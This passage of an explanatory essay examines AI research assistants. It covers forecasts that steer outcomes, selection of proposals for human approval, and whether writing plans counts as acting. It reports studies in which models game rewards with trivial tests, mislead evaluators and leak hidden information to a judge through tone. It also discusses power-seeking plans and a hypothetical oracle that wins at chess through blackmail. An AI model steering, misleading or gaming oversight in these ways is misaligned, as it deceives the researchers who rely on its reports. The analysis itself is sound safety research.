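Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no proper scoring rule avoids this problem in general. For every strictly proper rule, some reaction functions have a single fixed point that isn't the best-scoring forecast, even if the world damps the forecast's influence, as in the morale example. Under fairly mild smoothness assumptions, a randomly chosen reaction function will almost never have a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 that also scores best.

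To see why, suppose the predictor starts at a fixed point and shifts its forecast slightly. The loss in accuracy grows with the square of the shift, but the uncertainty of the outcome changes in proportion to the shift. A small enough shift in one direction therefore reduces uncertainty by more than it reduces accuracy, which improves the predictor's expected score. The exception is a fixed point where the uncertainty's rate of change is zero, such as a 50% forecast under quadratic loss.

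The same paper shows that, for a yes-or-no question under quadratic loss, the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the truth is at most the influence (the steepest slope of f) times the forecast's distance from 50%. In the morale example this limit is 0.2 × 6.7 points, or 1.3 points, which equals the actual gap. A predictor with little influence therefore has little to gain from misreporting, as long as people respond smoothly.

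For yes-or-no questions, developers who know a limit on how steeply the truth responds to forecasts can in theory construct a scoring rule that keeps the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as they like. But Oesterheld and colleagues show that any such rule is impractical, because it has to reward accuracy exponentially more at some probabilities than at others. A human expert might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near one half. A model trained on such a rule could be much less accurate where the rule rewards accuracy least.

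Such a rule would not solve the problem in the enzyme project either. The laboratory's sudden switch at 30% violates the assumption about steepness. Even if the laboratory responded more gradually, when there are several fixed points the rule favours either the highest or the lowest, regardless of which is better for the laboratory.

When a question has three or more possible outcomes, as when a trial can succeed, fail or prove inconclusive, no proper scoring rule gives such a guarantee. For any given amount of influence, there is a margin of error that no proper rule can guarantee to beat, and as influence weakens, this margin shrinks only in proportion to it. This matters for research because most questions about experiments have more than two possible answers.

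Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated questions with five outcomes, using quadratic scoring and 948 random reaction functions. The distance between the best-scoring forecast and the truth (the square root of the summed squared errors) averaged 0.10, and the median was about 0.08. Because the reaction functions were random, we can't infer from these figures how large the errors would be in a real laboratory.

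### Where the incentive could come from

The calculations so far assume a predictor that minimises its loss with full knowledge of how people will react. A real system gets its behaviour from training, and whether training rewards steering depends on details that look minor.

Developers can update a predictor after each outcome by taking the outcome as given and moving the forecast towards it. This kind of update doesn't depend on what would have followed a different forecast, so it can't favour a forecast for its effects. In the morale example, an initial forecast of 30% leads to a success rate of 42%. Moving the forecast to 42% leads to a rate of 44.4%, and moving it again leads to 44.9%. The forecast approaches 45%, the fixed point at which it equals the success rate it produces. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several training methods of this kind lead to fixed points.

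Developers can instead use reinforcement learning, in which the system tries different forecasts and training strengthens those that score well against the outcomes that follow them. If the funding predictor sometimes forecasts 2% and sometimes 60%, the 2% forecasts will score better, and training will push the system towards them. Both methods can use the same proper scoring rule, so an auditor who checked only the rule wouldn't learn whether training rewards steering.

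Taking outcomes as given doesn't guarantee a good result either. If a funding predictor happens to start at 20%, almost every project will fail and its forecast will settle at 2%, while one that starts at 40% will settle at 60%. The laboratory can lose the enzyme project just because of where the predictor started. The low forecast influences the outcome, but this isn't steering, because nothing selected the forecast for its effect.

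The incentive can also extend across many questions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that making the world more predictable might be a good way to maximise the long-term accuracy of predictions. A system with that objective could accept a worse score now to get easier questions later.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes small tests of whether a learner will make a worse prediction now to make a later one easier. In one test, a learner predicts two random numbers at each step. Both have a mean of zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But a prediction above 0.5 for one of the numbers makes the other perfectly predictable at the next step. Under ordinary training, the learner almost never predicted above 0.5 for that number.

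Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, in which many copies of the learner train in parallel and copies of the best-scoring fifth regularly replace the worst-scoring fifth. With large populations, the learners often gave up accuracy now to get easier questions later, even though the performance measure had not changed. More frequent replacement also made this more common.

In another test, the learner plays a game against its own previous move. Cooperating loses the learner half a point immediately and earns it a full point on the next turn. The training counts only the immediate reward, so the learner should never cooperate. Selection among copies again produced the far-sighted behaviour. Q-learning, a simple method that estimates the value of each move from past rewards, also produced it in three runs out of five, with no selection at all. Because the learner tended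 to repeat its moves, it usually cooperated just after a previous cooperation, when rewards were high, and so overestimated the value of cooperating. Avoiding selection among models therefore doesn't rule the problem out.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service whose readers become more interested in whatever topic appears at the top and drift away if they dislike it. These readers change under any recommender. With selection among 20 copies, the recommender became accurate sooner, and readers' interests changed faster and further. At the same level of accuracy, the readership changed more with selection than without it if the recommender was more than 60% accurate, and less if it was less accurate.

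Krueger and colleagues kept the tests extremely simple so that a learner would find the incentive if the training exposed it. The results show that selection can reward steering that ordinary training ignores, but they leave open whether a large model would find a subtler opportunity to steer in a laboratory's funding decisions.

Still, this kind of selection could happen to research predictors without anyone planning it. Suppose a company runs two versions at different laboratories. Both give correct forecasts, but when a question has two fixed points, one version tends to give the low one and the other the high one. After a year the company keeps the version with the lower average loss, the one whose forecasts stopped more projects. Customers could do the same by buying whichever predictor has the best record, and Hudson lists economic competition among the possible sources of this incentive.

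Research is slow, which limits such selection. A forecast about a two-year project can't be scored until the project ends, and by then the developers have probably replaced the model. Selection would therefore act mainly on forecasts of short, cheap experiments, such as an eight-day test of a protein variant, where wrongly discouraging an idea also does less harm.

### Training on the past

Developers could avoid rewarding steering by training a predictor only on a fixed set of past results. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues for this approach in training the predictor at the centre of Scientist AI. The model's output now cannot change the result of an experiment that ended in 2019, so no forecast can earn a better score by influencing that result. The paper also rules out choosing later predictors by what happened after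 deployment, since that selection would reward steering again. A predictor trained this way may still forecast the effects of its own announcements, but training gives it no direct reason to favour one effect over another.

This answers the worries about reinforcement learning and selection, provided that developers keep to the rules. Hudson raises the further possibility that the incentive could appear through generalisation. On past data, a model that reports what is true and a model that reports whatever will score best give identical answers, so training doesn't favour either. Their answers differ only once people read and act on the forecasts. A capable model might recognise that it can now affect the outcome, and developers couldn't predict its response from its past scores. Hudson also considers models that search through possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score.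 If training on past data produced such a model, it would have the incentive too.

Bengio and colleagues reply that a predictor would need coordinated errors across many questions to cause the kind of harm they consider. They argue that such predictors are a tiny fraction of all possible ones, and that nothing in training favors them. From these and other assumptions, they prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. The argument seems persuasive against elaborate deception, which requires many false answers to fit together.

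Training on past data helps less with the enzyme project, because a single forecast of 2% is enough to stop the work, and that forecast would be correct. The training removes the systematic push towards 2%, but it doesn't determine which of the two correct forecasts the predictor will give. According to Heitzig, the Scientist AI programme currently leaves that choice to audited human judgement. He would have the system report a set of probabilities rather than choose one.

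Past data can also reflect how people reacted to earlier expectations. Krueger and colleagues cite a case in which asthma patients had a lower predicted risk from pneumonia because doctors had been treating them more aggressively. Relaxing their treatment because of that prediction would have endangered them. Similarly, a model trained on decades of grant records might assign low odds to the kinds of project that reviewers seldom funded. Its forecasts would help keep those projects unfunded, even though nothing in its training rewarded that effect.

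### Forecasts by language models

Ashokkumar and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2026 that language models can predict the results of social science experiments. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) asks the same question about machine learning, where experiments can use a lot of computing time. An obvious use for such a model is to skip experiments that it predicts will fail.

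Nobody can check a forecast about an experiment that was never run. If developers leave skipped experiments out of the score, a predictor's average improves whenever its low forecast leads researchers to skip an experiment whose result is hard to predict. This scoring rewards the predictor for stopping uncertain work even more directly than in the funding example, where a stopped project still counted as a failure.

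Developers also train language models on real outcomes. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) describes a method in which a model generates pairs of reasoning traces for a question. The developers rank the traces by how close each one's forecast came to what happened, and fine-tune the model on the rankings. If the events were already settled when the model made its forecasts, the forecasts could not have changed them, so this training can reward only accuracy.

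The same method could favour the forecast that stops work if people had acted on the forecasts before it ranked them. Suppose the pair of forecasts for the enzyme project is 2% and 60%, and the laboratory sees only one of them. If it sees 2%, the project fails 98% of the time, and 2% is the closer forecast whenever the project fails. If it sees 60%, the project still fails 40% of the time, so 2% is the closer forecast in 40% of cases. If the laboratory saw each forecast equally often, the ranking would favour 2% in 69% of cases, the average of 98% and 40%.

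No published experiment seems to have tested whether a language model trained on the outcomes of its own forecasts learns to steer those outcomes. Researchers could test this without much expense by simulating a laboratory with a funding threshold and training two copies of a model, the first by reinforcement learning on its own results and the second by updates that take each outcome as given. If the first copy drifted to low forecasts from starting points where the second settled at 60%, the reward for steering would be the likely cause.

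The closest evidence comes from Hudson's experiments in a toy environment, where predictors learned to manipulate when the training rewarded it. Removing the reward undid this more slowly and less fully than training the predictors to compete with each other for accuracy. If large models behave the same way, developers who find that their scoring has rewarded manipulation can't assume that fixing the scoring will remove the manipulation a model has already learned.

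## What happens when proposals are selected because researchers accept them?

When researchers' acceptance determines which proposals are selected, the selected proposals look better than they are. A researcher who judges proposals before the experiment makes some error, so selecting the one she rates highest favours both good proposals and ones she overrates. This happens when developers train a system by rewarding drafts that researchers approve, and also when a program ranks finished drafts by how likely researchers are to approve them.

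*Artificial Influence* (2023) lists this kind of selection as one reason AI systems might be more persuasive than people. A system can write many responses and send only the most persuasive one, much as a politician with a team of speechwriters can pick the best speech. But the selected text can be persuasive even if it was written without any aim to persuade.

### How much of a high score is quality

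Suppose a proposal's judged score is its true quality plus the judge's error. Suppose also that quality and error are independent and that each follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average proposal then has a quality of 0, and about one in 44 has a quality above 2.

The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.24. Judged scores have a larger standard deviation, √2 or about 1.41, because quality and error both vary. The best-looking of 1,000 proposals therefore scores about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6 on average. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread, so on average only half of that score, about 2.3, is quality.

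A less reliable judge, whose error has a standard deviation of 2, picks a worse proposal and rates it more highly. The top score rises to 3.24 × √5, or about 7.2, but quality accounts for only a fifth of it, about 1.4.

More generally, if the error has standard deviation σ and the highest of N standard normal draws averages M, the winner's judged score averages M√(1 + σ²) and its true quality averages M/√(1 + σ²).

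| Proposals (N) | Error (σ) | Winner's judged score | Winner's true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 2 | 3.4 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 7.2 | 1.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 10.9 | 2.2 |

Writing more proposals still helps, which is a good reason to use such a system. But the overestimate also grows, even for the better judge, from 1.1 points with ten proposals to 3.4 with a million. A human colleague might bring three ideas to a meeting, while a language model can write a thousand overnight. If a researcher has learned how far to trust an impressive proposal by working with colleagues, she will trust the system's best one too much.

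Assuming normally distributed errors is also fairly optimistic. Suppose that five of the 1,000 proposals contain a false claim that the judge can't detect and that adds 10 points to the score. One of those five will almost certainly win, with a judged score of about 11.6. Its true quality will be only about 0.8, so this blind spot lowers the winner's quality more than all the judge's ordinary errors do.

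A program that assembled the drafts at random, without any information about researchers, could produce the same numbers, and ranking its drafts by approval would still be steering. Unlike ranking, training also changes what the system writes next time. Bengio and colleagues point out that training on human feedback explicitly rewards outputs for their effect on the people who evaluate them, and they count this among the pressures towards systems that steer.

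### Approval, results and citations

Researchers can judge every draft quickly and with little effort before running an experiment. Selecting proposals by their approval rewards quality, but also whatever else makes a draft look good to a busy reader, such as clear prose, a confident tone, a fashionable topic, or a claim that would take a week to check.

Rewards based on experimental results are harder to exploit than rewards based on researchers' acceptance. If the enzyme assistant is rewarded for the activity that remains at 65 °C, a persuasive rationale for the proline swap doesn't increase the reward once the variant is tested. But a researcher still has to accept a proposal before it is tested. The assistant can also make success more likely by proposing an hour of heating instead of a day, or a variant that everyone already expects to work instead of a risky one. If the assistant also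 analyses the data, as Robin does, its own analysis can inflate its reward.

Citations and other signs of a paper's later reception take years to accumulate, and they reflect attention as well as merit. A paper on a crowded topic has more potential citers. A proposal can also gain citations by drawing other laboratories into its topic, so a widely used assistant could partly create the popularity it gets credit for.

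In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citation counts to build a system in two stages. They first trained a model, Scientific Judge, on 720,341 pairs of papers, each pair from the same field and period. The model saw only titles and abstracts and had to pick the paper with more citations. The best version was right on 82.7% of test pairs, where an answer counted only if the model picked the same paper when the order was swapped. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6%.

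Scientific Judge had learned more than which authors or topics are popular. Its advantage over the untrained model persisted when Tong and colleagues compared papers linked to the same academic or papers on closely matched topics. However, it also predicted which papers would get more attention online, with 86.3% accuracy, so its predictive accuracy doesn't show how much of what it learned is about merit.

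In the second stage, a model called Scientific Thinker read a highly cited paper and wrote a group of follow-up ideas. A small version of Scientific Judge compared the ideas in pairs, and each idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won. The new ideas had no citations, so Scientific Thinker learned from the judge's approval instead. The judge had been trained on citations and served as a model of the research community, in place of a researcher.

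Three other language models then compared ideas from the trained 30-billion-parameter Thinker with ideas from the same model before training, and chose the trained model's idea in 81.5% of cases. When Tong and colleagues ran the training with a judge that had never learned from citations, the win rate was still 73.0%. Most of the gain over an even split therefore came from training against a language-model judge, whether or not that judge had learned from citations. The ideas may have improved, or training may have made the abstracts match preferences that language models share.

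Experiments could settle this, but Tong and colleagues acknowledge that they ran none. In their published sample of the model's reasoning, the model proposes rewarding certain attempts for their potential, tentatively suggests a way to measure it ("maybe a confidence threshold?"), and then brainstorms titles. A judge that reads only titles and abstracts gives the model little reason to return to how potential would be measured.

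*LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) uses another record of how papers were received: where they were published and how prestigious the outlet was. Untrained frontier models did little better than chance on its tests, so it proposes learning from this record instead of from written criteria. An assistant trained against such an evaluator would learn the preferences of past editors, including any that researchers in the field now regret.

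### Wrong answers that became more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) clearly demonstrates that people can approve of incorrect outputs. It studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers reward a language model for outputs that people would rate highly, usually using an automatic substitute for the raters. The researchers applied this method to small models that answered questions about long passages or wrote short programs. Evaluators then had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program, and earned more for correct verdicts.

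After the training, evaluators' approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the task and the reward, while correctness barely changed. Wen and colleagues also examined the questions that a model got wrong both before and after training. For the passages, the share of these wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one reward and from 47% to 70% with another. For programs, it rose from 30% to 48%.

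The programs show how this can happen without anybody planning it. Wen and colleagues had noticed that their evaluators usually try a program on a few simple inputs, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. After training, some of its wrong programs passed all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, although the model had never seen those tests. Before training, its wrong programs typically failed the first test. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on tests. The evaluators spent slightly longer on them than on the earlier programs and still made more mistakes.

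When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for actually being correct, it became more accurate and its remaining errors misled people far less often. So the problem was the flawed reward rather than reinforcement learning in general.

The models were weak by today's standards. The evaluators weren't researchers judging work in their own field, and they had very little time. Nobody would commit a laboratory to eight days of work after three minutes' thought, but a researcher might well spend less time than that on each proposal in a list of thirty.

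### Research ideas before and after the work

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, tested researchers' judgement directly. They took 43 ideas for improving language models' results by changing the prompt, 24 from an AI system and 19 from human experts. Reviewers in an earlier study had already rated the ideas as written proposals. Si and colleagues randomly assigned each idea to a researcher, who spent about 100 hours carrying it out and wrote a short paper. New reviewers then rated the results without knowing where the ideas came from.

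| Score (1–10) | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure before the work, but lower on every measure afterwards. With so few projects, the human ideas' final lead could be due to chance, but the larger drop in the AI ideas' scores is statistically significant on all four measures. For most measures, an idea's score before the work was only weakly related to its score afterwards. Among the AI ideas, those rated more exciting before the work tended to be rated less exciting than the others afterwards.

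We would expect this pattern from the arithmetic of selection. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the AI system wrote 4,000 seed ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament, so the ideas that reached the reviewers had already beaten many others. The human experts did not have a comparable pool of ideas to choose from.

The match isn't proof, though. A language model judged the tournament, so the tournament would favour ideas that human reviewers overrate only if the reviewers and the model liked the same misleading features. It may also be that all the system's ideas sound better than they are, whether or not they win. Carrying out a random sample of the losing ideas would help to distinguish these explanations.

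Poor execution is a less likely explanation. The researchers with AI ideas spent less time on them, 94 hours on average against 113 for the other group, but reviewers gave both groups about the same marks for code quality and for sticking to the original idea. The AI system ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and a newer one might write ideas that hold up better when tested. The result may also not apply to ideas in other fields, since an idea about prompts is very different from one about an enzyme.

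An idea may earn credit for work that nobody will do. Six of the AI ideas, for example, included an evaluation by human judges, in one case native speakers of several languages, and reviewers found this exciting. The researchers who had to carry out the projects replaced it with automatic scoring to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human evaluation. Leaving out these six ideas doesn't change the overall result, but a system trained on the first set of scores would have learned to propose expensive studies.

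### Persuasion through volume

Selection can only find persuasive text if the system can write it, and current models can. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had AI systems and people try to change strangers' minds in 18,978 online conversations. The experts in the title were persuaders, including world-champion debaters. The people they tried to persuade were survey participants, mostly discussing British policy, so the study doesn't show that an AI system can persuade an expert about her own subject.

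The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points compared with a neutral chat, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with a professional fundraiser added about 7 pence to the average donation, and one with an AI system added about 21 pence.

The AI systems' advantage seems to come mostly from quantity. They wrote about 294 words per reply, against 54 for the debaters. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were nearly as likely to suspect their partner of making things up when few of the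 partner's claims were false as when many were.

If the same holds for research proposals, then selecting for approval will favour long ones packed with supporting claims, true or not. A page limit would be an easy defence. Knowledge of the subject might also help, though it made only a modest difference here. The AI systems' lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among people who knew more. A researcher who knows her enzyme is much better prepared than either group, but a good assistant will often be most useful just outside her speciality, where she is less prepared.

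The effects mostly faded. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, an initial shift of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9. This is less reassuring for research than for politics, because researchers can order the DNA for a proposal while they are still persuaded by it.

### What a researcher can check

Researchers, however, aren't survey participants, and they can check a proposal. How much this helps depends on what there is to check and when.

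Before the experiment, a researcher can check whether the cited papers support the claims, whether another group has tried the same mutation, and whether the design includes a proper control. She can also look at where the residue sits in the protein and redo the arithmetic. These checks could catch many of the errors that survive review. In the study by Si and colleagues, reviewers who saw only the ideas almost never raised missing comparisons or high costs, and they paid little attention to experimental details. Reviewers who saw the finished projects raised all of these, including some problems that a checklist could have caught 100 hours earlier.

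Only the experiment shows whether the proline variant keeps its activity at 65 °C. Reviewers know this and tend to score proposals without settling whether they will work. One wrote that an AI idea would be worthy of any conference if the experiments succeeded, but that its value was "entirely dependent on how the experiments turn out". A high score of this sort reflects how exciting the result would be if the idea worked. Selecting for such scores favours proposals that promise spectacular results, regardless of their chance of delivering them.

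If the laboratory runs the proline swap, neither the check nor the experiment will show what the next idea on the list would have given, whether the swap succeeds or fails. A successful result also won't show whether the laboratory ran the right test. A variant that survives an hour in a clean tube may be useless in a vat of shredded bottles, and the group may spend a year on it before anyone tries it there.

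Checks also lose much of their value once a system has trained against them. Wen and colleagues' evaluators wrote and ran tests, but the training had already favoured programs that pass simple tests. It therefore helps if a laboratory keeps some of its checks out of training. In the arithmetic above, a second judge who took no part in choosing the winner, and whose errors were independent of the first judge's, would give it about 2.3 on average, which is its true quality. If the two judges' errors had a correlation of 0.8, she would give it about 4.1, and the laboratory would have a second enthusiastic review that added little information.

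This suggests choosing a second judge who tends to make different mistakes from the first. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that language models reviewing papers focus too much on technical validity and pay less attention to novelty than experts do. Such a model could be a worse judge than an expert and still give a useful second opinion on a proposal whose novelty excited the expert.

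When tests are quick and inexpensive, the laboratory can also rely less on judgement. If it tested the five proposals that looked best out of the 1,000 and kept the one with the best result, the expected quality would rise from 2.3 to about 2.9, assuming that the tests measure quality exactly. Choosing the best of all 1,000 would give 3.2. FutureHouse did something like this with Robin's top five drugs, but no laboratory will run five two-year projects just to choose one of them.

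### Rewarding foreseen merit

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, argue against rewarding a system for the results of its actions, which developers who distrust approval will be tempted to do instead. They propose a training method that never uses such rewards.

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits earlier steps with the rewards of later ones, so a system can learn to do something odd in the first step because it raises the reward in the fifth. Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) rewards each step separately. An overseer estimates how useful the step will be later, without seeing the outcome, and this estimate is part of the reward. The system can still learn to plan ahead, but training only encourages plans whose point the overseer can see.

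In one experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program and had to run it against those tests. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial, such as ten tests with the same answer. Its measured reward went up, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had kept back. With MONA and the same feedback, the measured reward was lower but the programs were better.

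An AI research assistant could learn a similar trick if its developers rewarded it for results. It might recommend a lenient assay in January, then in March propose variants that pass it, and each recommendation would look reasonable by itself. MONA removes the reward for setting this up, even if nobody in the laboratory notices that the assay is lenient.

MONA doesn't remove the problem that this section began with. A proposal is a single step, and the overseer's estimate of its merit is the same as approval before the experiment, so the same selection arithmetic applies. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a system under MONA has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but keeps an incentive to influence the approval itself, for example by making a human rater expect good results. They advise combining MONA with methods that help people evaluate single steps, and keeping each step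 small enough to evaluate. For the enzyme group, that would mean approving an eight-day test and then reassessing, rather than approving a two-year programme.

MONA can also rule out good proposals that an overseer doesn't recognise as good. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo made a move against Lee Sedol that expert onlookers took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues accept that their method would probably miss such moves, and they don't recommend it for present systems. In research the loss could be serious, because a proposal that every sensible reviewer rejects occasionally opens a new field. Such proposals are far more often wrong, but reviewers can't tell in advance which ones will succeed, and this is the argument for taking results into account when judging them.

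Si and colleagues suggest feeding the results of finished experiments back into the system, either to revise its ideas or directly as a reward. Farquhar and colleagues tested something close to this. Their model had to summarise loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the summary alone. In the data, nationality predicted the right decision perfectly. With ordinary approval of each step, the decisions of the model trained with MONA didn't depend on nationality. But when approval of a summary depended on how well a fixed copy of a model made the decision from it, the trained model learned to describe applicants of some nationalities in a warmer tone. The fixed copy responded to the tone, so information about nationality still reached the decision.

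A smarter judge can have the same effect. Farquhar and colleagues consider using a prediction market, where traders bet on how well a plan will do. Traders who noticed the hidden nationality would bet that the summary would score well and have no reason to explain why. In the enzyme laboratory, traders who noticed that the assay was lenient would bid up every variant they expected to pass.

As a middle course, a laboratory could train its reviewers, human or machine, on experiments that the assistant had no part in proposing. Si and colleagues suggest one version of this, a model that learns from published results to predict whether an idea will work. This would reduce the reviewers' error without rewarding any proposal for its own consequences. However, the assistant would still be training against reviewers with blind spots, and reviewers trained on past experiments will probably be least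 reliable on proposals unlike anything people have tried.

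## Is producing a plan already a way of acting?

Producing a plan is a way of acting if a system picks the plan because of what readers will do after seeing it. But a system can also pick a plan because it would work if carried out, without considering whether anyone will carry it out.

Researchers disagree about how much safer this difference makes a system. Some think a very capable planner is dangerous because of the plans themselves, so it matters little why the system prints them or who carries them out.

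### Intellectual problems and outcomes in the world

Ngo, an AI researcher, and Yudkowsky debated this in an online chat in September 2021. Ngo hoped that AI systems could do much of the research needed to make AI safe before they became dangerous. He thought this work was less dangerous because it was closer to "solving intellectual problems" than to "achieving outcomes in the world". Yudkowsky replied, "Every AI output effectuates outcomes in the world." He argued that if a powerful system with bad aims can set off dangerous chains of events through its outputs, describing its work as intellectual in a code comment doesn't make it any safer.

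Yudkowsky later asked people not to present any single point from the debate as his main argument, because he chooses his points according to what the other person doubts. His replies to Ngo contain several separate claims, and a reader can accept some of them without the others.

The claim about outputs is true, but it concerns influence rather than steering, so it applies equally to Google Maps.

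Ngo expected a system trained mainly to make predictions to lack much of what people use to pursue their goals, so it could understand the world better than people do while being much less of an agent. His evidence was GPT-3, a language model that could do a range of reasoning tasks without seeming to pursue much of anything. Yudkowsky thought that GPT-3 had memorised many shallow patterns, and that harder problems would require more general methods, which would also work for other purposes. He gave the example of a system that learns to drive red cars very well. It will also be able to drive blue cars, even if nobody trained it on them, although its developers might get it to refuse.

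The two were closer on mathematics. Yudkowsky thought it plausible that a system could prove formal theorems better than any human without being an agent. Science seemed harder to him, partly because people have to judge a scientific answer, whereas a computer can check a formal proof. A scientific system also has to form hypotheses about the real world, and it may have to search for experiments whose results would differ depending on which hypothesis is true.

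The enzyme assistant does this. Before it can suggest an hour at 65 °C, it has to work out what various treatments would do to the protein and which result would be most informative. So the assistant has already done some planning, even though people run the experiment. A system that only analysed observations it had no part in producing could skip this step. Yudkowsky called that kind of science "more dangerous than math but maybe less dangerous than active science".

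### A planner that only writes plans down

Ngo then described a system very close to a theoretical assistant, one that makes much better plans than any human but only writes them down for people to read. Yudkowsky asked, "By what criterion is it selecting the plans that humans look at?" He also saw no obvious gain in safety from having somebody read a superintelligent system's DNA sequence for a molecular machine and retype it into an email, rather than letting the system send it to the laboratory directly.

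He is right about the retyping, because a person who copies a sequence she doesn't understand only adds a delay. But the enzyme researcher understands the proline swap, so the retyping example doesn't show that a human reader never makes a difference.

Ngo had expected Yudkowsky to answer instead that developers would train the planner with feedback on its plans and so get plans that earn good feedback, which is the problem of selection for approval. Yudkowsky replied that his objection would remain even if the developers avoided this and got exactly the planner they had asked for, because its plans would still lead to high-scoring outcomes when people followed them. He thought asking for a planner that didn't select for outcomes was like asking for water that isn't wet, since a plan is a path to an outcome.

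Ngo responded by proposing a planner that takes a hypothetical situation and a goal, and returns a plan that would achieve the goal in that situation. It reasons about consequences without trying to bring any about. Yudkowsky agreed that such a system was possible in principle and might be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous", but he doubted that training on hypothetical situations would reliably produce a system whose goals concerned only hypothetical situations. He also pointed out that a plan that would harm its readers in the hypothetical situation might harm its actual readers too.

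Yudkowsky's other objection was that anybody could describe the real world to this planner as its next hypothetical situation. The planner would then be planning for our world without any internal change. When Soares suggested that people would still see a difference between describing a plan and executing it, Yudkowsky agreed, but said a single extra line of code could remove that difference.

This resembles Tallinn's argument about the master program, and it doesn't show that an unconnected planner is already acting. Even with the real world as its input, Ngo's planner identifies what would work if somebody did it. It would have to change further before it chose answers for their effect on the person asking.

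### The search for plans that work

A stronger version of the argument applies even if no one connects the planner to anything. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* presents it as a paraphrased conversation between John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, and the LessWrong writer Raemon. Wentworth asks Raemon to imagine a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. Power and resources help with almost any difficult project, so most of the plans near the top would involve acquiring them. Most ways of doing so would conflict with what people value, because human values are complicated and a plan can succeed without respecting them.

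Wentworth describes a list of plans, with no agent involved, and argues that the danger comes from searching the list for a plan that works. An honest oracle that returned a plan from near the top would therefore probably return a harmful one.

Raemon considers a researcher who would read each plan and discard the harmful ones. She might not be able to tell which are harmful, and might have to read a huge number before finding a good one. Developers could train the oracle to print only plans that seem reasonable, but this might favour plans whose harm is hard to see.

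Soares had made a similar point in his notes on the 2021 debate. He imagined a plan for founding a company that makes its founder rich almost every time, whatever goes wrong. To be that reliable, the plan must cover how to respond to all sorts of obstacles, including competitors, perhaps by finding and exploiting their psychological weaknesses. Such a plan is frightening even if the system that wrote it had no goals.

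How far this applies to a theoretical assistant depends on the request. An enzyme made of 300 amino acids has 5,700 possible single swaps, since each position could hold any of 19 others. A search through those swaps can't return a plan to take over a factory, because the list contains only swaps. A request for a plan to rid the world of plastic waste could return one, since laws, money and control of factories would all help.

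Wentworth's claim about the list also isn't enough to predict what a real system would print, because a real system doesn't draw at random from all the plans that would work. A language model trained on scientific papers, for instance, will tend to write proposals like the ones in those papers. This tendency makes harmful plans less likely when ordinary methods are good enough. It is less reassuring when the request is for something nobody has managed by ordinary methods, which is when a very capable assistant would be most useful.

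### Replacing cancer with chess

In a comment under the dialogue, Ngo tested the argument by replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks, ranging from beating a chess grandmaster to taking over the galaxy. The argument clearly fails for chess, because chess programs beat grandmasters without seizing anything. He thought it very likely fails for writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, and guessed that it also fails for proving the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics. He was willing to accept it for taking over the galaxy. Founding a billion-dollar company, curing cancer and several other tasks fell in between. Since the argument has the same form in each case, Ngo asked what makes curing cancer more like conquering the galaxy than like playing chess.

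The test shows that Wentworth's argument needs a further premise about which tasks are dangerous, but it doesn't show that searching for a cure for cancer is safe.

One commenter proposed that the danger depends on how hard a task is and how much it involves the real world. Proving the Riemann hypothesis is hard but isolated, while running a company means dealing with customers and rivals. Ngo found this reasonable, but asked why the danger should begin at that level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level, and nobody gave him a threshold. Another commenter suggested that a system able to outwit business competitors is only a small step from realising that it could outwit people in general. This is plausible for a system that runs a company in a crowded market, but less so for one that finds a better drug.

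Others argued that even chess is unsafe. One imagined an oracle that has information about the world outside the board and chooses advice to maximize its user's chance of winning. It advises the user to ask the opposing grandmaster how his trip to Madrid went. The grandmaster concludes that the user knows about an affair, so he loses on purpose.

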